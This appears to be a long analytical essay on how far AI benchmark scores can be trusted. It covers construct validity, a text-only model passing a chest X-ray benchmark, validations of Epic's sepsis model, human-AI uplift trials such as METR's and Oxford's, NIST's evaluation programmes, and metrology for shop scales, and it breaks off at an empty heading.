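| Background concept | Everything people mean by "mathematical reasoning", from splitting a bill to proving a theorem |
| Systematised concept | The ability to solve unfamiliar school-level word problems by valid steps |
| Measurement instrument | 100 new problems, a prompt that asks for every step, and rules for marking the steps and the answer |
| Measurements | The model solves 71 of the 100 problems |

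The test-makers turn the background concept into a systematised concept by choosing one meaning and listing its observable signs, called indicators. Here the indicators are a correct answer and valid steps, and a problem counts as solved only if it has both. The test-makers then build an instrument to measure these indicators and apply it to a model. They check whether the results support the intended interpretation and, if necessary, revise the definition or the instrument.

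The definition of reasoning can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model answers 86 of 100 questions correctly but uses faulty steps in 15 of those answers. It scores 86% if reasoning means reaching the right answer, and 71% if the steps must be valid too.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test, without first defining precisely what the test should measure. MATH, a set of competition problems, associates mathematical reasoning with problem-solving, while FrontierMath associates it with potential contributions to mathematical research. A model can therefore do well on one and badly on the other without the results contradicting each other. Some scores on mathematics tests also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

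Separating the levels also lets more people take part. A mathematics teacher doesn't need to understand the grading software to object to the definition of reasoning, and an engineer can find a bug in the software while that definition is still disputed. Wallach and colleagues admit that getting AI researchers to adopt the framework will take a lot of work. But a benchmark-maker who has already thought through the assumptions mostly needs to write them down.

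### How benchmark papers define and defend their constructs

Bean and colleagues' review shows how often this step is missing. The reviewers narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 benchmark papers, using keywords, then a language model, and finally expert readers. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. That leaves only about 41% of the papers with a widely agreed definition.

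In 61.2% of the papers, the construct combined several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring them separately, because a single total score can hide which one a model lacks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others like it, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

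The individual percentages are rough, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations. They want benchmark-makers to define the ability precisely and to test separately for other skills the task requires. A model that fails to produce a required file format, for example, may still have the ability in question. They also recommend studying the wrong answers. If most failures on a reasoning test come from misread instructions, the test is partly measuring how well models follow instructions.

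Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reached similar conclusions after reviewing about 100 critical studies published between 2014 and 2024. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but do not speak for the Commission. They sort the criticisms into nine connected problem areas. The problems include poor documentation, biased data, weak construct validity, commercial incentives, gaming, and "unknown unknowns", meaning failures nobody has thought to test for. They also criticise the habit of testing a text model once and in isolation, when many systems now handle images and sound and interact with people and other software.

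Eriksson and colleagues selected studies mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, so their review is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does. They plan to follow it with a framework for trustworthy benchmarks, which would help the Commission with its task under Article 15(2).

### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could score highly on it without seeing any X-rays, so a high score does not prove that a model can read them.

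They trained a small version of Qwen 2.5, a text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from the benchmark's public training set, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, including a private set, it beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that read as though it had examined an X-ray.

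Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, because the original Qwen model came out about nine months before the benchmark. The model must have learned from patterns in the training questions. For example, a question about which side of the chest contains fluid implies that there is fluid, and some findings are much more common than others. A test-maker cannot assume that a language model that passes such a test has looked at the pictures, although a radiologist who passes almost certainly has.

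The experiment exposes a weakness in the benchmark, but it doesn't prove that other models don't use the images, since the small model had been trained on 100,000 similar questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore tested four leading models from 2025, without special training, on six other image and video benchmarks. When the researchers left out the pictures without saying so, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average.

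That figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because even random guesses earn marks. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its score. A model that guessed at random would score 20%. GPT-5.1 beat that by 41.5 points with images and 23.8 points without, so it kept 57% of its lead over guessing.

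### Controls that expose the shortcut

The simplest control is to ask the same questions without the images, though the wording of the prompt affects the result. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Benchmark-makers have often used such prompts to find questions that don't require the image, so they have probably overlooked many. A text-only model trained on the benchmark's own questions, like the one Asadi and colleagues built, can find patterns that people miss.

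Repairing a benchmark afterwards is harder. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left only 23–26% of the questions on three benchmarks. But lucky guesses alone would remove many sound questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the questions left in MicroVQA, below random guessing, partly because the procedure keeps questions whose text misleads the models. The researchers recommend the method only for comparing the models used in the clean-up.

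A better control is to swap the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, most of them about whether a particular finding was present. They then repeated the questions about findings with another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should stay the same if the second patient also has the finding, and change if only one of the two patients has it. The table shows how often four of the systems changed answers that had been correct.

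| System | Accuracy on all questions | Changed when the finding was the same | Changed when the finding was the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |

A perfect reader would score 0% in the third column and 100% in the fourth. Gemma used the image but kept nearly half its correct answers when they should have changed. Mistral changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so its changes did not depend on the finding. LLaVA-Med, a model made for medical images, answered "yes" to every question.

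The text-only model scored higher than two of the systems that were given the X-rays. It reached 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes". But on the questions that required the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50% to 73% for the AI systems. Lotfinia and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

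Swapping the image is more informative than removing it, because a model may behave oddly when it receives no image. When shown a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, the three language models that normally used the X-ray either declined to answer or said "no".

### Starting with the claim

The ReXVQA score of a text-only model is worthless as evidence that it reads X-rays, but it is good evidence that the model can answer more questions of the same kind. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, build their method on this distinction. They ask people to state the claim first and then work out what evidence it needs:

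1. Decide whether the claim is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot.
2. Check whether the test measured that same thing or something else.
3. If it measured something else, decide whether the argument depends on a construct in between. "Good at olympiad problems, therefore good at reasoning, therefore good at algebra" needs evidence for both steps.

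Their main example is a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Claim | What it concerns | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system solved 75% of these problems | What the test measured | A correct answer key and fair marking |
| It can answer linear-algebra questions from a textbook | A different criterion | Similar content, or results on some textbook questions |
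| It reasons about mathematics like a human expert | A construct | Coverage of the main parts of reasoning, agreement with other reasoning tests, and controls for memory and shortcuts |

Salaudeen and colleagues consider the second claim reasonable because, they write, olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques such as linear algebra. This is doubtful, since school mathematics is enough to solve olympiad problems. A tester could settle the second claim by giving the system 100 questions from the textbook, which would be far easier than proving a claim about general reasoning.

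The method can save a buyer a lot of work. A tax office doesn't have to establish that a model "understands income tax" if it can check the model's replies to real letters. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon cannot safely observe the outcome, so it has to argue from a construct and needs much more evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues set no fixed threshold for enough evidence, and Wallach and colleagues say only that the standard should be higher when more is at stake.

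### Is there only one ability to measure?

Some researchers doubt that tests can separate abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, because one general ability may explain most differences between models. Desai and colleagues' results partly support this view. A single ability predicted models' answers on reasoning and knowledge tests about as well as two separate abilities did, and the study's findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

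But two abilities can rise together without being the same. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and shoe size are strongly correlated because both increase with age. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so we would expect the large ones to be better at almost everything.

Desai and colleagues suggest removing the general factor before comparing tests, though they did not do so themselves. A simple way is to calculate a partial correlation:

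partial correlation = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Here *r* is the correlation between two tests, and *a* and *b* are each test's correlation with general ability. Suppose a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate at 0.85, two reasoning tests correlate at 0.90, and each test correlates at 0.90 with general ability. Removing the effect of general ability lowers the first two correlations to 0.21 and 0.47. The gap between them widens from 0.05 to 0.26, so the reasoning tests clearly have more in common with each other than with the knowledge test.

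General ability does not explain the near-opposite rankings on refusal and over-refusal, or the disagreement among bias tests. For now, developers have good reason to report separate safety results, but separate "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores may contain less information than they seem to.

### Prediction without a construct

Another objection is that a benchmark can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues accept this for claims about a criterion. They also cite evidence that training methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks. That may be enough validity for a team choosing between two training methods.

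Such predictions depend on the new model resembling the old ones. Suppose a hospital finds that ReXVQA scores predicted the diagnostic accuracy of 20 image-reading models. It then applies the same relationship to the text-only model, which has the highest score, and buys a system that cannot process X-ray images. Knowing how a model gets its answers helps a buyer recognise when an old correlation no longer applies. An imperfect benchmark is still worth keeping for prediction, provided that someone keeps checking its scores against real outcomes.

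### Who decides what counts?

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that better statistics cannot solve the problem, because the choice of what to measure is also a matter of power. Success on prominent benchmarks brings money, citations and trust, mostly to laboratories that are already rich. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets, which found that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones and that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. A model could do well on such a test of "world knowledge" while knowing little about most of the world.

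Statistics cannot determine whether valid steps are part of mathematical reasoning, or whether a joke about old people counts as bias. People have to choose those definitions, but once they have agreed on one, evidence can show that a test does not fit it. ReXVQA, for example, is not a reliable test of whether a model looks at X-rays, regardless of anyone's political views.

Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never checked, and others can check it later, as Bean and colleagues did with GSM8K.

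The framework of Wallach and colleagues is a practical response because it lets people who will never read the code comment on the definition. In their example of a test for demeaning language, people with disabilities might point out that the definition doesn't cover calling them "inspirational". If the Commission supports a benchmark for recruitment software under Article 15(2), it could publish the definition of a "good candidate" before anyone writes test cases, so that job applicants and trade unions can object while the definition is still easy to change.

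## Why performance changes in real use, and how to measure it there

A benchmark score measures how a system performs under test conditions, which can differ from workplace conditions in several ways. Suppose the tax office gives its staff a model that scored 86% on a sound benchmark. The public's letters may cover other subjects than the test questions did. Staff may leave out facts when they describe a case to the model. The model's answer may arrive after an adviser has drafted a reply. The office may also care less about correct answers than about how many people write again because they didn't understand the office's reply. Any of these differences can make the model less useful than its score suggests, and each needs a different fix.

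### Different cases

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the test and the cases met in use. In its mildest form, only the mix changes. If the model gets 90% of salary questions right and 60% of questions about rental income, its overall accuracy depends on how common each type is:

accuracy in use = sum over all types of case of (share of that type in use × accuracy on that type)

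A model that answers 90% of salary questions and 60% of rental questions correctly would score 87% on a test with nine salary questions for every rental question. In an office whose letters are split evenly between the two, its accuracy would be 75%. The office could predict this drop without new testing if the benchmark's makers published results by type and the office knew its own mix. The prediction would be wrong if accuracy within a type also changed, for example because parliament had rewritten the rules on rental income since the test. Only new cases with up-to-date answers can reveal such a change.

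The best-known medical example is a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had the condition.

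Differences in patient populations can explain part of such a gap. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests.

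But the Michigan researchers mainly blamed a difference in definitions. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Because the company and the hospital measured different things, the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 does not cleanly measure how badly the model transferred to new patients.

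The definition of sepsis alone can substantially change a model's measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from the second version of Epic's model, covering 198,494 visits to nine Massachusetts hospitals in 2024, with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under the one most common in clinical research and 0.85 under the one used for public-health surveillance.

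The same data show how much the mix of cases matters. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of those patients are easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. Even if two products are equally good, a company that includes these patients in its test will report a much better figure than one that counts only admitted patients. A hospital that finds a lower figure than the company's should therefore compare definitions and patient groups before concluding that the model has failed.

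### Different surroundings

An early warning is useful only if it comes before the staff have acted. Among the 2,552 septic patients in the first Michigan study, the model identified 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays in total, about 38 for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up. AUROC and sensitivity do not reflect this, because they count a correct alert the same whether or not treatment has already begun.

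The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, so in the records it looks as though the model predicted the disease. When researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The model had learned a real pattern, but on the ward it would often flag sepsis that doctors already suspected.

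Each alert also takes staff time, and people who see many false alarms begin to ignore them, which doctors call alert fatigue. Whether a ward can check 18% of its patients depends on how many nurses it has and what other alarms they must answer. A hospital with a dedicated sepsis team might do well with an alert that would overwhelm staff elsewhere. A company cannot measure these effects by testing the model on stored records.

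### Different users

Language models do very well on medical exam questions, and many people now ask them about their symptoms. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, and colleagues at Oxford tested whether people who ask the models for help actually get the medical information the models can provide. They released the study in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

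The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten that doctors had prepared. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in spring 2024, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

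| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot did at least as well as those with one. Accuracy at naming the condition was about 60 points lower when people used the models than when the models were given the case directly. Accuracy at choosing the action was only about 12 points lower, mainly because the models were mediocre at it even on their own.

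In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition at some point in roughly two thirds of the conversations or slightly more. About 25 percentage points of the loss came from conversations where the model never named one, often because people left out important details. About 35 more came from conversations where the model did name one, but people did not pick it out or did not keep it in their final answer. A better medical model would do little about this second loss. A chatbot that asked for the missing symptoms and ended with one clear recommendation might reduce both.

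Cheaper tests without human participants did not reveal the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do when using the models. When the team had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people and failed in different places. This fits the earlier finding that testing customer-service agents with simulated customers gives inaccurate results.

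The trial is an imperfect guide to real use because its participants were acting out illnesses they did not have, and someone in pain may describe the symptoms more fully, or less calmly. The three models are also more than two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions, so the size of the gap is out of date. The result is still a good reason for developers to test a medical chatbot with people before claiming that it helps them.

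### Different outcomes

Programming benchmarks usually measure whether code passes a set of tests. A company that pays for software wants code that its programmers can accept and maintain, and wants it sooner or at a lower cost. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has studied both outcomes.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) found that maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, which used models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They also reviewed the human-written fixes that the projects had originally accepted. They approved only 68% of those fixes, so METR adjusted the rejection rate for their strictness, which gave the figure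 of about half. Some of the AI changes were badly written, and others broke something that the tests did not cover.

The models had one attempt and no comments from a reviewer, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. With the same opportunity, the models might have produced acceptable code. But a manager who expects a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified to fix 80% of their team's bugs without further work is likely to be disappointed.

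METR measured time in an earlier randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers brought 246 tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. They already knew the code very well, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting and correcting the output.

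The gap between belief and measurement may be the trial's most lasting result, because many companies judge AI tools by asking staff how much time they save. The 19% figure comes from one group of experts using the tools of early 2025. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

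Both results are consistent with no effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some of the keenest AI users. As the tools improve and their effect grows, it becomes harder to find people who will work without them, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable.

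### Twenty-eight cases of failure

Examples like these may suggest that benchmark scores generally fail to carry over to real use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues this from 28 cases: nine each from education and health care, six from software engineering and four from law. The paper describes three recurring faults. Benchmarks can measure what is easy instead of what matters, use a short test as evidence of lasting benefit, and report averages that hide harm to particular groups.

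One case shows the first and third faults together. American health insurers chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted their costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Without this bias, 46.5% of the patients enrolled automatically would have been Black, instead of 17.7%. The algorithm could predict costs accurately and still select the wrong people, so a larger or harder test of cost prediction would not have exposed the problem.

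The list cannot show how common such failures are. The paper describes no search for cases and no rule for including them, and its table lists only systems that did well on some measure and then disappointed. Such a list would look the same whether 5% or 95% of systems failed in use. The number of cases also changes within the paper, from 28 to 25 to 24.

The entries vary in quality too. One combines research on memory with a conjecture that AI summaries harm learning, and another rests partly on allegations that the company denied. Several concern older statistical tools or hospital alarms, although the paper is about generative AI. The table describes the outside test of Epic's sepsis model as showing "high or reasonable" performance, but the main text correctly reports that the model missed 67% of cases. The collection is more useful as a checklist of things that can go wrong than as evidence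 of a general rule. Mondal and Bhardwaj consider benchmarks necessary but insufficient for systems that can do serious harm.

### When the gap closes or reverses

Their list omits the sepsis model's later history. In 2022 Epic released a second version, a different type of model that each hospital can train on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three test sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. They set the alert at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases under study.

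| Health system | AUROC | Alert score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Cases caught, counting the excluded ones as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 48% |

One result is slightly below Epic's range, one is inside it and two are well above it. At the same four sites, the first version had scored between 0.65 and 0.84. So a company's own figures can be accurate, or even understate performance.

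Local training probably explains some of the improvement. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before switching it on, so the study can't show how it would perform without that work. The case mix probably helped too. Half of the visits at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, which suggests that many were emergency patients who were easy to classify, so the higher AUROCs at these two systems do not prove that the model works better there for patients who stay longer.

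The alert scores in the table show why a hospital should not copy another hospital's settings. A score of 14 was enough at Michigan, while Emory needed 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's, it would get many more false alarms.

The last column in the table corrects for an exclusion. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because the scores are unreliable until then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its patients the alert will catch has to include them.

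Measured accuracy also depends on how alerts are counted. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point during their stay, but only about 2% of individual high scores came in the four hours before sepsis began. The first figure suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list. The second is closer to what a nurse experiences when every alert needs an immediate response, though a hospital can silence repeat alerts for the same patient.

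After a system is released, its alerts can also help make its own predictions count as correct. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and Wong, Currey and colleagues used those orders to identify infections. The effect was probably small, because they found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The Massachusetts hospitals avoided this problem entirely by hiding the scores from clinicians, and they still measured 0.89 under the same definition of sepsis.

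Neither study examined whether the second version saves lives, and many hospitals still don't have it. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health-care organisations, which together ran 731 hospitals, had the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Benchmarks can understate a system's usefulness for other reasons. Many allow the system one attempt and no questions, while in real use a person can explain an unclear task, reject a poor draft and ask for another. Some tests mark good work as wrong, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified found. A benchmark of whole tasks may also give no credit for half-finished work that saves a person an hour. Whether a benchmark overstates or understates usefulness therefore depends on the job, and an evaluator has to measure it.

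### Finding where the performance is lost

An evaluator can learn most by changing one condition at a time. The tax office could proceed like this:

1. Run the model on the benchmark questions.
2. Run it on a random sample of real letters, with all the facts supplied.
3. Let staff use it on similar letters in a quiet room.
4. Let them use it on a normal working day, and record the outcome that the office cares about.

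If accuracy fell from 86% to 84% at the second step and then to 60% at the third, the problem would lie mostly in how staff use the model. The office would gain more from a form that asks for the missing facts than from a model with a higher benchmark score. If the large drop came at the second step instead, the higher-scoring model would help more.

Organisations can carry out the second step on live data with a silent test, in which the system makes predictions that nobody sees. Dutta and colleagues ran one for more than five months, and their system scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. A silent test puts no patient at risk, though it requires computing time and work to connect the system to local records. It reveals problems with cases and definitions, but it cannot show whether staff would believe the alerts, act on them or tire of them.

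### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) includes people in its tests, which have three levels (NIST, 2024). In model testing, the evaluator checks what an application can do with prepared inputs. In red-teaming, people try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it as ordinary users would.

Combining the levels of testing can separate problems that a single score would mix up. Suppose a travel assistant gives correct routes for every prepared request, and determined attackers rarely get it to say anything harmful. If one in five ordinary users still ends up on the wrong train, the fault probably lies in how the assistant handles vague or changing requests. The first two levels alone would not have revealed this problem.

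Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, NIST reported in November 2025. Seven is enough to try out a procedure but far too few to show how AI applications perform in general. The programme had begun 18 months earlier. AI models change a lot in that time, so such results will often describe products that have since been replaced.

The main drawback of field testing is the human labour it requires. A new model can answer a thousand benchmark questions overnight, but field testers have to hold conversations, report on them and start again when the product changes. Submitting organisations also have to document their models, safeguards and internal rules.

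ARIA's field tests also have a problem with external validity. Recruited testers follow a scenario and have less at stake than someone who will miss a real train. The sample of products may also be skewed, because NIST tests only what owners choose to submit, and a company with a poor product has little reason to volunteer. Owners can remain anonymous in the published results, which may encourage more of them to take part, but buyers then cannot tell which product did badly. ARIA's purpose is to improve the methods that other evaluators use, and NIST does not present it as product testing.

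### The TEVV-Athlon framework

An organisation that wants to run its own assessment may get more from NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announced a draft numbered NIST AI 200-2 in August. The framework has four stages, starting with the organisation's own objectives and ending with an assessment tailored to them.

The assessment consists of "Events", "Tools" and "Blocks". The organisation uses Events and Tools to test the system, and they produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The tax office might want to know whether the model's replies are correct and whether people understand them. It could hold one event in which advisers mark the replies, and another in which members of the public read a reply and explain what they have to do next. Because the two events would measure separate concepts, the results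 would show if replies were correct but people couldn't understand them.

The draft includes a worked example and practical guidance, and NIST intends it for anything from simple statistical models to AI agents. Comments closed on 6 October 2026. Among other things, NIST asked for better definitions of "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification", which suggests that even these basic terms are still unsettled.

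How long this takes depends on the events an organisation chooses. A panel of advisers might mark 200 letters in a week, while a study of how the public responds could take months. The organisation also needs someone who can turn a vague goal into something measurable, and small public bodies often lack such a person.

The framework's flexibility is also its weakness. If two tax offices design their own assessments, nobody can compare the results, and a company testing its own product could pick events it expects to do well in. The framework organises the work, but its users still have to show that results from their events predict performance in daily use. Shared events for common jobs would help with both problems. For instance, ten tax offices could use the same reading test for letters and add their own events for local rules.

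### Uplift studies

The most direct way to find out whether a system helps people is to compare those who have it with those who don't. Researchers call this an uplift study:

uplift = result with the AI system − result without it

Researchers assign the system at random, as in a drug trial, so that the groups with and without it are otherwise alike on average. The Oxford trial randomised people, and METR's trials randomised tasks. Testing the model alone could not have produced these results, because such a test includes no comparison without the system.

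Such studies need a lot of data. Suppose the tax office randomly assigns 600 letters, half to advisers with the model and half to advisers without it. The replies are correct in 78% of cases with the model and 74% without. The uplift is 4 points, but its standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 300 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 300) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +11 points, so the model might have made the replies worse. To detect a real improvement of 4 points in 80% of such studies, the office would need about 1,800 letters in each group. At half an hour per letter, both groups together would take roughly 1,800 hours. The office would need still more letters if only a few advisers took part, because replies by the same person tend to be similar in quality.

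Trials cost more when the participants are specialists. METR's first trial had 246 tasks of about two hours each at $150 an hour, or about $74,000 in pay, not counting the cost of analysis. Even so, the confidence interval for AI's effect ran from almost no slowdown to a slowdown of about 40%. METR compared the same person's work with and without AI on different tasks, which at least removes differences in skill between people.

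Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the study can still differ from real use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and found methodological problems at every stage, from design to use of the results. The tax office example illustrates some of them. The developer may replace the model halfway through the study. Advisers in the comparison group may consult a chatbot on their phones, which makes the uplift look smaller. Advisers with the model may improve with practice, so a one-week study would underestimate its value. They may also lose the habit of checking the rules, which such a short study would miss.

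Paskov and colleagues describe shared libraries of tasks and fixed, numbered versions of the test setup as emerging solutions. Both would make it easier to repeat a study when a new model appears. But shared tasks will fit any particular workplace less well than tasks drawn from its own work, and they can leak into training data.

The comparison also has to match the decision. Mondal and Bhardwaj distinguish between what people can do while they have the AI and what they can do afterwards without it. An employer who will always provide the tool may care mainly about performance with it, but a school needs to know how pupils perform without it, since a pupil who writes better essays with a chatbot may have learned nothing. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want separate results for each group of users, because gains for senior staff can offset losses for junior staff in an average.

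Governments also use uplift studies to assess dangers, such as whether a model helps untrained people with a harmful task. Evaluators cannot let participants complete the real task, so they use a harmless substitute. The result depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real task, which is again the problem of construct validity. A small uplift on the substitute might mean that the model is safe, or that the substitute was too easy for the group without AI or too hard for both groups.

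NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, released draft guidance on these studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. The draft calls the subject "SI-driven uplift", where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

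## What metrology can and cannot offer

One tax office's uplift study is useful to another only if both measure the same thing in the same way. Metrology, the science of measurement, solved this problem long ago for physical quantities. A kilogram of apples from a shop in Lyon weighs very nearly the same as one from a shop in Leipzig, although different companies made the two scales and different inspectors checked them. Recital 74 of the AI Act cites the EU's laws on measuring instruments like these when it calls for AI benchmarks.

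### What the law requires of a shop scale

The rules for scales are in the European Union's *Directive 2014/31/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). A scale must show mass in a legal unit, such as grams or kilograms. The directive also sets a maximum permissible error, the largest allowed difference between the reading and the true mass, which depends on the load and the scale's accuracy class. For a typical shop scale that weighs up to 15 kg in steps of 5 g, the limits are:

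| Load | Limit when the scale is new | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 kg | ±2.5 g | ±5 g |
| 2.5 to 10 kg | ±5 g | ±10 g |
| 10 to 15 kg | ±7.5 g | ±15 g |

The scale has to meet its requirements over a temperature range of at least 30 °C and despite normal changes in the mains supply. A slight tilt must not affect it much, and its design must not make fraud easy.

An inspector checks the scale by putting test weights of known mass on it. A laboratory has calibrated those weights against more accurate ones, and the chain of calibrations continues up to the national metrology institute. According to NPL, the British institute, each country has one, which maintains the national measurement standards and links them to the international system of units. Inspectors come back at intervals set by national law, because scales drift with age and use.

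### Defining what the test measures

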